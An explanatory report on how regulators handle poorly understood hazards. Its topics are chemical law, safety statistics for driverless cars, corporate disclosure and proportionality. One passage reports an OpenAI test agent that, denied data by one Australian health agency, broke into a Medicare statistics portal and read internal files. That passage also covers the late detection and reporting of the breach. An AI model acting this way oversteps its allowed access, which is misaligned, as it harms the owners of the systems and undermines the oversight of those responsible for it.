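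The original TSCA identified chemicals by their molecular structure, regardless of size. So in 2008 the EPA decided that a nanoscale version of a listed chemical was not new if it had the same molecular structure. Makers of very fine titanium dioxide, for example, did not have to give notice. Nanotubes differ in structure from graphite, so the EPA could treat them as new. It required some producers to protect workers with respirators and to pay for a 90-day inhalation study in rats. Even the old law could therefore deal with a nanotube if officials classed it as new and acted before the notice period ended. Since 2016, production can no longer begin just because the EPA misses the deadline, but the agency must still decide what counts as new.

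The EU made a different mistake. REACH at first exempted carbon and graphite from registration because their risks seemed minimal. The EU withdrew the exemption in 2008 after noticing that the same chemical register entries also covered nanoscale forms. But there were no clear rules on separate data for those forms until explicit requirements took effect in January 2020, so a company's file could be complete and still describe mainly the ordinary material. The one-tonne registration threshold is also poorly suited to nanotubes, because an amount below it can still contain a great many fibres.

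In both systems, the developer's duty to supply evidence was of little use until somebody recognised that a change in size or shape could create a new hazard. A regulator can guard against this delay by asking for new evidence whenever a familiar substance is sold for properties it did not have before. Under this rule, nanotubes would need testing because they are sold for properties that graphite lacks.

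### The two laws in 2026

Both laws remain in force. The European Commission promised in 2020 to revise REACH but missed its target of proposing a revision by the end of 2025. In early 2026, Republicans in both houses of the US Congress published draft bills that would loosen TSCA.

Bergeson & Campbell's *House Releases Discussion Draft Of Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the more sweeping version. Under it, the EPA could find that a new chemical may pose an unreasonable risk only if that risk was "more likely than not" to occur. Even when the EPA identified a risk, it would no longer have to issue an order to address it. This would undo much of the 2016 reform for the chemicals about which least is known. The EPA cannot show that the odds of harm exceed one half when nobody can estimate them, and a chemical with a 30 per cent chance of causing serious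 harm would pass. The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks* reports that the Senate draft would soften one requirement from "will not present" an unreasonable risk to "is not likely to present" one.

The complaint behind the drafts has some substance. At a Senate hearing in March, summarised in National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation* (2026), the chemist Richard Engler testified for an industry coalition that the EPA now finds a possible risk in the vast majority of new chemicals and restricts even some biodegradable ones that qualify for its own list of safer ingredients. Delay can then keep an older, more harmful product in use instead of its replacement, which is Sunstein's objection in practice. Michal Freedhoff, who ran the chemicals office under President Biden, replied that the draft could stop the EPA from getting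 data it needs. She added that about a quarter of the agency's staff had left within a year. A rule that forbids production until officials have decided works badly without enough staff.

Congress put the changes off until after the midterm elections. It extended the EPA's power to charge companies fees under TSCA only until 11 December 2026 (Mondaq, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). After the Democrats won both houses, Aidala wrote in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026) that the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but was unlikely to rewrite the law.

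For chemicals already on sale, however, the EPA still has to prove its case. On 15 September 2026 a federal appeals court struck down its 2024 rule on methylene chloride, an industrial solvent, and the finding of risk behind it, citing legal errors and too little evidence. Bergeson & Campbell's *Recent Federal Developments for October 2026* (2026) calls the ruling the most influential on TSCA since *Corrosion Proof Fittings*. Another court had already sent back the EPA's rule on the flame retardant decaBDE for the opposite reason, that the agency lacked evidence for leaving some kinds of exposure unregulated. According to National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), the agency is also falling further behind its legal deadlines and is unlikely to order more tests until it has reviewed company studies that are not due until 2027.

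### Is Europe more cautious than America?

REACH and the European ban on hormones in beef have given the EU a reputation for precaution. The political scientist David Vogel argued that the United States was stricter than Europe until around 1990, when the two changed places. The most thorough test of this idea began with *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) and later became part of the book *The Reality of Precaution* (2011).

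Earlier researchers had mostly compared a few famous cases. Hammitt and colleagues instead gathered 403 published lists of risks, merged duplicates to get 2,878 separate risks, and drew 100 at random. For every year from 1970 to 2004, they judged whether Europe or the United States had stricter rules on each risk, scoring +1 for Europe, −1 for the United States and 0 for a tie. Two researchers scored each risk independently, settled their differences by discussion, and recorded how confident they were.

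The average scores for Europe and the United States over the whole period did not differ significantly. Europe became slightly stricter after 1990, but by 2004 it led by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1. The most common pattern was a tie throughout, in 33 of the 100 cases, though the researchers entered 12 of those ties by default because they had found no rules on either side. In another 20 cases one side was stricter for the whole period, Europe in 11 and the United States in 9. Europe became stricter relative to the United States in 21 cases and less strict in 14, while the other 12 changed in more complicated ways. Only five cases showed the full reversal that Vogel described.

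Vogel replied that his claim concerned important health and safety risks that businesses cause. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, re-examined the sample and judged that businesses caused at least 80 of the 100 risks. All five exchanges were among those 80, which raised their share only to 6 per cent. Wiener and colleagues also did not accept that counting each risk equally had hidden a European lead on the important ones. The United States had been stricter since 1990 on both tobacco and fine-particle air pollution, arguably the deadliest risks in either book.

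The random sample makes this much better evidence about regulation in general than a handful of famous disputes, but it is weaker evidence about precaution. The researchers scored how early and how strict the rules were without establishing what scientists knew at the time, so a prompt rule against a well-understood danger counts as much as one against a merely suspected danger. They also scored the rules as written, not as enforced. The scores end two years before the EU adopted REACH, so they don't reflect its effects.

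Vogel and his critics agree that Europe has been stricter than the United States since 1990 about chemicals, genetically modified food and beef hormones. The United States was stricter about the risk that blood donors could pass on the human form of mad cow disease, when nobody could yet estimate the odds. Wiener and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to particular crises and to the institutions that had to respond to them.

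## How much a record of safe use can prove

A company that has to show its product is safe often points to how long people have used it without harm. Such a record soon rules out high rates of harm, but it rules out low rates very slowly, and many of the harms that regulators worry about are rare.

### The rule of three

Suppose 3,000 patients take a new medicine in its trials and none of them suffers liver failure. The medicine may be harmless to the liver, or the risk may be small enough for 3,000 people to have escaped it by luck. If each patient has a chance p of liver failure, the chance that all n patients escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians ask how large p can be before such luck becomes less than 5 per cent likely:

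- Set the chance of a clean record at 5 per cent: (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- Take logarithms: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n

If a trial finds no cases of a side effect among n patients, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For a trial of 3,000 patients with no liver failure, that limit is 1 in 1,000. If a million people later took the medicine, up to about 1,000 of them could suffer liver failure without contradicting the trial at that confidence level.

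The 95 per cent confidence attached to such a limit means that if the risk were above the limit, a record this clean would turn up at most 5 per cent of the time, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). People easily misread it as a 95 per cent chance that the risk is below 1 in 1,000. A regulator who reviewed 20 medicines that each harmed 1 patient in 1,000 should expect one of them to come through a trial of this size with no cases.

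In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, did the equivalent calculation for driverless cars. American roads saw about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which is how far the cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to drive that far. If the cars sometimes killed people, showing that they were 20 per cent safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles.

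### Waymo's record

The driverless taxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the RAND figure. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of average human drivers on ordinary streets in the same cities. It reports 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95 per cent fewer that killed or seriously injured someone. The second figure amounts to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

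Independent researchers have found much the same on a smaller scale. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by an American road-safety institute, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and finds 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The institute could not make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors because companies must report crashes but not mileage.

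Neither comparison shows whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo's table combines deaths with serious injuries and gives no separate death rate. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance, which is too few for a reliable comparison. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks accidents involving robots, lists one death in Waymo's record, from a San Francisco crash in January 2025. Even if that was the only death, the upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or roughly 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles. That is well above the human figure of 1.09, so the mileage is too short to show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people.

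The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, provided that fatal crashes have much the same causes as crashes that cause serious injuries. The national death rate is a rough comparison because it includes deaths on motorways and country roads, which Waymo leaves out of its own comparison.

Figures for single cities are even weaker evidence. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only about two in the 8.6 million miles it drove there. There is about a 15 per cent chance that they would have had none.

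### Using what engineers already know

The rule of three uses only the record, although engineers usually know something about a car before it goes on the road. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge. The assessor starts with a "prior", a set of probabilities for how dangerous the car might be, and updates it as the miles accumulate. But when a record contains few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, and assessors can rarely justify one shape over another.

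In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example "I am 90 per cent confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver". Many priors fit that statement, and the assessor updates the one least favourable to the claim that the car is safe enough.

In this example, the least favourable prior puts 90 per cent probability on a good car that is exactly 100 times safer than a human driver. It puts the other 10 per cent on a bad car that is only just more dangerous than a human driver, because a car that narrowly fails is the hardest to catch by testing. The odds that the car is safe enough therefore start at 9 to 1. The good car would drive 69 million miles without a death about 99 per cent of the time, and the bad one about 47 per cent. Such a record is thus 2.1 times as likely with the good car, and it raises the odds to 19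 to 1, a probability of 95 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues' method requires 69 million miles, compared with 275 million under the RAND approach. But if the assessor starts out only 10 per cent confident, it requires 476 million. The required mileage also rises sharply when there are deaths. In a case with 43 deaths, the method requires about 16 times as many miles as the RAND approach to support the same claim.

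The saving depends entirely on the initial 90 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it might come from a separate safety system, such as one that just stops the car, which engineers can check by established methods. But such assessments can be badly wrong, and Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples.

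Strigini (2025) shows that a small chance of wrongly certifying a product as safe can account for most of the risk to its first users. If 90 per cent of newly certified airliner models crash at most once in 10 million flights, but the other 10 per cent crash once in 100, a passenger on a brand-new model faces a crash risk of about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the chance that the certificate is wrong. After 500 uneventful flights, the risk would fall below 1 in 100,000, because a model that crashed once in 100 flights would almost certainly have crashed by then. Early use can expose very dangerous products, but it is a poor way to distinguish a good product from one that falls slightly short.

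### Confidence bootstrapping

A regulator who permits use in steps needs to judge at first only whether the next step will pass without an accident, not whether the product will be safe for its whole life. A short record of safe use can help with that judgment, and Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) work out how much in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. They describe a process called "confidence bootstrapping", in which some initial confidence justifies a little use, and safe use then justifies more.

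One of their cases involves driverless test cars that each cover 10,000 kilometres a month. Before the first one sets out, the decision-maker is 80 per cent confident that the cars would have at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, which over a short trial is practically the same as none. The decision-maker also wants at least a 90 per cent chance that each new step will be free of accidents. Under these conditions, any period of safe driving supports three times as much again:

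- One car drives safely for a month, which supports three cars for the next month.
- Those three also drive safely. The total is now 4 car-months, which supports up to 12 more, and the fleet grows to nine cars for the third month.
- After that month the total is 13 car-months, which supports another 39, or just over four months for nine cars.

A bad fault would probably have caused an accident already, and a very slight one is unlikely to cause one in the next step. The most worrying fault lies in between, and the method sets the multiple by assuming that any fault is of that kind.

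Larger steps need more confidence from other sources. Bishop and colleagues calculate how sure a decision-maker must be, before any use at all, that the system has no dangerous fault:

| Size of the next step compared with all safe use so far | Initial confidence needed for a 95% chance of no accident |
|---|---|
| 100 times | 95% |
| 10 times | 93% |
| 3 times | 90% |
| The same | 82% |
| One fifth | 50% |
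| One twenty-fifth | 7% |

A record of safe use is almost no evidence that a hundredfold expansion would be safe, so the decision-maker is relying on what the engineers believed at the outset. For an expansion of a fifth, the record is enough even if the engineers initially thought safety only as likely as not. The first step should be small, because there is no record yet and the decision depends entirely on initial confidence.

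A regulator who grants permission in months rather than miles can misjudge how much further driving a safe record supports. If a safe record supports five times as many further miles, a year of safe driving by a fleet of fixed size supports five more years. If the fleet grows steadily, the year supports only about a year and a half more, because later months contain far more driving.

The method also has no way to handle accidents, so a single one destroys all the confidence built up so far. That is reasonable in a small trial, where an accident would be alarming, but even an acceptably safe fleet will have accidents once it is large enough. Bishop and colleagues leave that case to future research.

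### When the car or the road changes

These calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same, but developers of driverless cars keep updating the software and moving into new cities. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death and is about to start in another. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs another 19 million miles there to support the same claim. If the assessor is only 80 per cent confident, it needs 170 million, more than it needed in the first city, because the engineers' original 90 per cent confidence applied to the first city and there is now only weak reason to extend it to the second. The same reasoning applies to a new version of the software.

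*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) describes a hypothetical car that has driven safely through autumn and winter and will now drive in the same city in spring and summer. Even if the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the new season is no more dangerous, 1,000 safe traffic situations from the colder months replace only about 120 from the warmer ones. Adding more old evidence hardly helps, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable. The figures are illustrative and the example assumes that the software stays the same, but it supports giving old evidence partial weight rather than discarding it or counting it in full.

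Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine how the level of detail in past operating records affects the assessment of a safety monitor that either lets the car carry on or makes it intervene, for instance by braking. A log might record four mistakes in 50,000 decisions without specifying whether the monitor braked for nothing or failed to brake for a pedestrian. They find that assessors who use such a log can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious. Even a detailed log leaves some doubt, because if the car brakes and nothing happens, somebody still has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise.

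### Dangers that a clean record misses

Some dangers are individually so rare that testing is unlikely to encounter them. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, argue that such dangers can still be common when taken together. Suppose there are 1,000 different situations a car cannot handle, and each arises on average once in 100 million miles. A developer that collects 100 million miles of data will miss about 370 of them, but one of the missed situations will arise about every 270,000 miles.

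Koopman and Wagner also warn that a developer can build up a large total by driving in easy conditions. Waymo's cities get hardly any snow, so its record is no evidence about driving in snow. Koopman and Wagner conclude that a developer cannot settle whether a car is safe before releasing it. They say the developer should instead show good reason to expect the car to be safe, then track near misses and correct their causes before people are hurt. This works only if a danger gives some warning and the developer acts on it.

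The rule of three also assumes that trials are independent. Cars in a fleet share their software, so one faulty update could disable all of them on the same day. Trials for that kind of failure should be counted in updates or years rather than miles. Six years without a fleet-wide failure rule out only failures that happen more often than about once every two years.

Ordinary traffic presents a car with problems more or less at random, but a deliberate attacker looks for a problem the car cannot handle and then repeats it. Attackers also learn from each new defence, so a year without incidents may only mean that nobody has tried very hard.

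### Setting the tolerable failure rate first

A record can show that failures are rarer than some limit, but somebody has to choose the limit, and the EU AI Act does not set one. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority decide in advance how often a system may fail and in what range of conditions it must work. The developer would then have to show statistically that the system stays within that limit. They compare the decision to setting a speed limit, where society accepts that some accidents will still happen.

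One example is an automatic braking system that must recognise pedestrians. The tester takes an image that the system classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, with glare, a scratched lens or electronic noise. For each copy, the tester records the score the system gives its highest-scoring wrong answer, then fits a bell curve to these scores to estimate the chance that an alteration will cause a mistake. After repeating this for many images, the tester averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is within the limit. The test does not require access to the system's inner workings, so an outside body could repeat it after every update.

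The limit that Levy and Perl borrow from aviation, one failure in a billion hours, is far too strict for this test. Their formula would require about two billion billion images to shrink the margin to one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence. They acknowledge that the formula is very cautious, but even the rule of three would require three billion trials without a failure. A limit of 1 in 1,000 is more realistic and would require about 2.3 million images.

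The certificate would not cover attacks or conditions outside the agreed range, and the test could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. Language models are a particular problem for the test because their scores often do not follow a bell curve when testers add typing errors to the text. The authority's part of the scheme does not depend on this test, because the authority could publish a tolerable failure rate and let developers prove by any sound method that they meet it. According to Levy and Perl, no major jurisdiction has yet set such a rate for high-risk AI.

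## Getting the facts from developers

A failure rate is only as reliable as the records used to calculate it, and the developer usually keeps those records. A regulator may lack a fact because the developer withholds it, because nobody knows it, or because the developer could find it out but does not look. Not looking was a safe choice for chemical makers under the original Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA). Requiring developers to run tests can uncover facts of this third kind, but only on questions that somebody has thought to ask.

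AI companies already hold much of the missing information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers tell governments which models they are training, how safety tests have gone and which accidents they have narrowly avoided. Public databases at the time recorded harm from AI products already in use, but not near misses or suspected dangers.

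### When silence gives a company away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that companies will voluntarily disclose even bad news. Suppose five companies make drones, and their fault rates are one, two, three, four and five per thousand flights, respectively. Each company knows its own rate and can prove it. The regulator assumes that any silent company has the average rate of all the silent companies.

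If no company publishes, the average number of faults among the silent companies is three, so the companies with one and two faults gain by publishing. The average for the rest then rises to four, and the company with three faults gains by publishing too. That raises the average to 4.5, so the company with four faults also publishes. Only the worst company is still silent, which shows that it has the most faults.

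Voluntary disclosure works only if the regulator knows that every company has test results. If some have run no tests, a company with bad results can pass for one with none. When a hazard is poorly characterised, the regulator may not even know that there are results to ask for. Disclosure must also cost companies little, but publishing a fault rate may give evidence to injured people's lawyers. Finally, the audience must be suspicious enough of companies that stay silent. In laboratory experiments published in 2021, Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people were too trusting of silence, and that players with bad news often kept quiet.

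### DuPont and the duty to report

TSCA requires companies to tell the EPA immediately if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk.

DuPont had used PFOA, a detergent-like chemical, since 1951 in connection with Teflon products at a plant in West Virginia. PFOA stays in human blood for years. In 1981 the company studied pregnant workers and their babies and found that the chemical had crossed the placenta. The EPA had evidence of this only from animals, and DuPont did not send it the human results. By the late 1980s DuPont also knew that tap water in homes near the plant contained more PFOA than its own guideline allowed. When the EPA asked in 1997 for "known toxicological information" about PFOA, DuPont's reply left out the 1981 results. The agency received them in 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer in a class action against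 the company over the water.

In a memorandum on the case, the EPA put the theoretical maximum penalty for withholding the 1981 results at $183.8 million, based on daily fines for nearly 20 years. But its lawyers could not be sure of winning that much. The penalty would have fallen to $6.1 million if a judge had decided that withholding the results had not directly disrupted the agency's work, or to $16.6 million if only the five years before the complaint had counted. DuPont was ready to argue that the human results merely confirmed animal data it had already submitted.

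In 2005 DuPont settled all eight charges for $16.5 million, including a $10.25 million fine, without admitting liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*. The EPA called the fine by far the largest of its type it had ever obtained. Yet the whole settlement comes to only about $2,300 for each day the 1981 results went unreported.

DuPont's general counsel told ENR, a construction trade magazine, that the company had interpreted the reporting requirements differently from the EPA. Any rule that lets a company decide which results are worrying enough to report has this weakness. A stricter rule requires the developer to submit every result and register each study before it begins, so that a missing result is noticeable. But a company can still run fewer studies or design them to be unlikely to find anything. The volume of documents can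 also be a problem. During the settlement talks, DuPont sent the EPA 41 boxes of documents, mostly material the agency already had, and officials had to go through them to find three unreported studies on rats.

### Cruise and the video

Accidents should be harder to hide than laboratory results, because outsiders often know that something has happened. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The dragging mattered most to regulators, because it meant that the software had not recognised that somebody was under the car.

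Cruise staff met several agencies the next day and played a video of the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said it had seen the video only up to the first stop and had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that a poor internet connection had interrupted the video in some meetings. Cruise's staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had intended to deceive the regulators.

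Cruise's first written reports to the federal road-safety agency also left out the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million, and it paid a separate criminal fine of $500,000 after admitting to filing a false report to influence an investigation. The written report gave prosecutors a specific statement they could prove false. Officials and companies can argue for months about what a video call showed, so a regulator should require a full written account and the car's original data, with a deadline for both.

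### The Medicare breach

A deadline for reporting an accident usually starts when the developer discovers it. In June 2026 OpenAI was internally testing an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, by having it research medical spending. The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) recounts that it first failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance programme. It read internal files there. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the defence minister said the portal held only aggregated data (Jose and Thomas, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, 2026).

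TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI notified the government 84 days after the breach. The company found the breach on 11 August, about 54 days after it happened, while searching the records of past tests for misbehaviour. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the other 30 days to "validating and investigating the facts". It then emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff saw the email the next day, but the prime minister's office did not hear about it for nine days.

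A reporting deadline that ran from discovery could have shortened only the 30 days. To shorten the 54 days, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents more closely during tests. The government was responsible for the nine-day delay, and its systems had also failed to detect the break-in.

In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One was to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report security incidents "rapidly" or for refusing independent checks of their models. The review also suggested making it a crime for companies to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models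 from doing harm. That might do more than a reporting deadline to make companies look for problems, since leaving an agent unwatched would be hard to defend as reasonable.

### Boeing and delegated certification

A right to inspect lets officials see for themselves, but they need to know what to look for and have enough experts to understand what they find. Certifying a modern airliner takes a great many engineers, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of the work to manufacturers. Boeing employees known as authorised representatives check designs on the FAA's behalf, while Boeing pays their salaries and controls their careers.

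The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the plane handled. To compensate, Boeing added MCAS, flight-control software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing first designed MCAS to act only in unusual manoeuvres at high speed, but later extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail much further each time. A fault in a single sensor could trigger it repeatedly, as happened on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, in which 346 people died.

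Some Boeing staff had told the FAA officials responsible for airworthiness about the extension. But in a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled a separate FAA group, which decided how much training pilots would need. That group went on believing that MCAS worked only at high speed and left it out of its report, so pilots' manuals and training materials left it out too. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines and victims' families but including a $243.6 million criminal penalty. A jury acquitted the only employee charged.

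The transportation committee of the House of Representatives, which reported on the aircraft in 2020, also found problems among the authorised representatives. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered reported undue pressure.

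Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that gave the FAA more control over who could serve as representatives, forbade managers to interfere with the representatives' work, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. The law kept delegation, so Boeing still paid its representatives. Without delegation, the FAA would have had to hire far more engineers, and the best candidates often already work for the manufacturers.

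### Auditors in Gujarat

Third-party evaluators work for neither the developer nor the regulator, but they may still depend on the developer for income. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to have outside auditors measure their emissions. The factories chose and paid these auditors, and could dismiss them after a year.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator. Their two-year experiment covered all 473 factories subject to the rule in two heavily polluted industrial regions. They chose 233 factories at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four features:

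- The regulator assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent teams went back and repeated the measurements for a random 20 per cent of audits.
- In the second year, auditors could earn a bonus for accuracy.

Independent teams also checked factories under the old system and found widespread false reporting. Auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories were over the limit, when the true share was 59 per cent. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80 per cent, according to 3ie, which funded the study. IGC's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?* found that the new auditors' reports were statistically indistinguishable from the true readings.

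The factories' average emissions also fell by about 0.2 standard deviations, or a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the dirtiest factories accounted for most of the fall. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that the state used the more accurate readings to enforce its pollution laws, and that the difference appeared within six months. In January 2015 Gujarat issued a revised audit scheme with random assignment, set fees and re-checks.

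Because the factories in the new system were chosen at random, this is strong evidence that the new rules caused the improvement. But the researchers began assigning auditors at random, paying them centrally and re-checking their work all at once, so the experiment does not separate the effects of these changes. The auditors were also measuring familiar pollutants against fixed limits, and a second team could repeat their readings. Two evaluators looking for unknown dangers in an AI model might disagree in good faith, with no legal limit to refer to. Even if a developer did not choose or pay its evaluator, it might still control what the evaluator could see, which is also a concern with outside reviews of AI companies' risk reports.

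Independent evaluators must also be competent. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, responded to the government's plans by asking where the people to test AI models would come from.

### Whistleblowers and false statements

Employees can tell a regulator about things that an inspector would never think to ask about. Many laws forbid employers from punishing them for this, but some protect only people who report a crime or a breach of regulations, and a dangerous product may not involve either. Companies can also use contracts to discourage employees from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI used its exit agreements to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Even a well-protected employee has to recognise a danger before reporting it, which can be hard in a large company because the people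 who know the relevant facts may work in different departments.

Penalties for false statements deter lies, but they also give a company's lawyers a reason to say as little as possible. A regulator can counter this by making a named executive certify that a report leaves out nothing important. The executive then has a reason to ask questions inside the company, although an executive who would rather not know about problems may ask few.

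### When penalties discourage looking

Penalties can also make a company less willing to study its own product. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a company that divides a fixed budget between developing a product and investigating its harms. Spending more on investigation makes the company more likely to discover the harm but less likely to develop a product that works. The regulator acts only after the product goes on sale. It can fine the company for a proven harm, investigate an unknown harm itself, or, if the law allows, ban the product without proof.

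Suppose a product would earn £10 million and has a harm that would justify a fine but not a ban. If the regulator's own investigation finds nothing, the company's profit depends on the policy:

| Regulator's policy | Profit if the harm stays unknown | Profit if the company reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Allow products whose harm is unknown; fine of £4 million for this harm | £10 million | £6 million |
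| Ban products whose harm is unknown; fine of £4 million for this harm | Nothing | £6 million |
| Ban products whose harm is unknown; fine of £10 million for this harm | Nothing | Nothing |

The company gains from investigating only under the middle policy. But Figueroa and colleagues show that a regulator who makes the best decisions once a product is on sale will always adopt one of the other two policies. If the product's expected benefits outweigh its expected harm, the regulator does best to allow it, and the company is better off not knowing more. If the expected harm is greater, the regulator does best to ban the product until somebody learns more. The regulator in the model cares about consumers and ignores the company's profits, so it investigates too little unless fines transfer all the profits to consumers. Fines that large leave the company with no reason to reveal anything.

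This differs from a 1992 result by the economist Steven Shavell, who showed that strict liability encourages companies to find out about risks. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it studied the risks beforehand. In the newer model, it pays only if somebody proves the harm, and its own research may provide the proof.

Governments can encourage companies to investigate by limiting fines and banning some products without proof, but some of the banned products will be worth having. In the model's simulations, this approach is worthwhile only when the expected harm is fairly large. In one case, with benefits of 2 and an expected harm of 1.22, the company should ideally spend 34 per cent of its resources on investigating, but the best available policy leads it to spend nothing. When the expected harm is 2.46, the best policy leads it to spend 46 per cent,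 close to the ideal of 50. The exact figures depend on assumed curves that nobody has measured.

Competition can weaken the incentive further. In another simulation, a company with no rival spends 47.5 per cent of its resources on investigating harm. When two companies compete, each spends nothing on this if the one that spends more on development almost always wins the market. If luck matters much more, each spends about 31 per cent, and the chance that at least one discovers the harm rises to 52 per cent.

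The model assumes that a company's findings become public at once, which DuPont's did not. A company that can hide bad results has less to lose by looking for them, but the public gains little from what it finds. In a 2025 draft of the paper, Figueroa and colleagues recommended leniency towards companies that come forward with evidence of harm. Australia may do something similar. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, companies that report incidents on time can expect some protection from penalties. Such protection should depend on how quickly a company comes forward, or it would also reward one that waited 20 years.

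The model also assumes that the regulator cannot act before the product goes on sale. Under staged oversight it can, and it can penalize ignorance without banning the whole product. A drone company that has not studied how its motors behave in freezing weather could keep flying over farmland in summer but would not get permission for winter flights. If the company found and reported a fault, it would have to fix the motors but could then apply to fly in winter.

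## Matching the weight of oversight to the stakes

Most regulators scale their demands to the harm that could result, and they call this proportionate, though courts use that word to mean something else. For example, a regulator can reasonably ask a parcel company how its drones' motors behave in freezing weather, but it would be absurd to ask the same of a teenager flying a toy drone in a park.

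### Two meanings of proportionality

In European law, judges apply a proportionality test to particular measures. A measure must be suitable for its aim, no more burdensome than it needs to be, and not out of proportion to what it achieves. In 1990 the European Court of Justice heard a challenge to the ban on giving growth hormones to farm animals. The challengers, who included a federation of animal-medicine makers, argued that the ban was unsuitable because it would only create a black market, unnecessary because information and advice could calm consumers' fears, and excessive because it would cause heavy financial losses. The ban survived because the court would strike down such a policy only if it was "manifestly inappropriate".

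When regulators talk about matching oversight to the stakes, they more often mean sorting products into tiers beforehand, with heavier duties in the higher tiers. A product can be in the right tier and still be subject to an unsuitable rule. Passenger drones plainly belong in a high tier, for example, but it would make no sense to require them to carry a parachute that cannot open at the height they fly.

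Both tests are hard to apply to a poorly understood hazard. A judge cannot easily tell whether a milder measure would work as well against a danger that nobody has described. Tiers are even harder to set, because legislators have to define them before they have seen most of the products.

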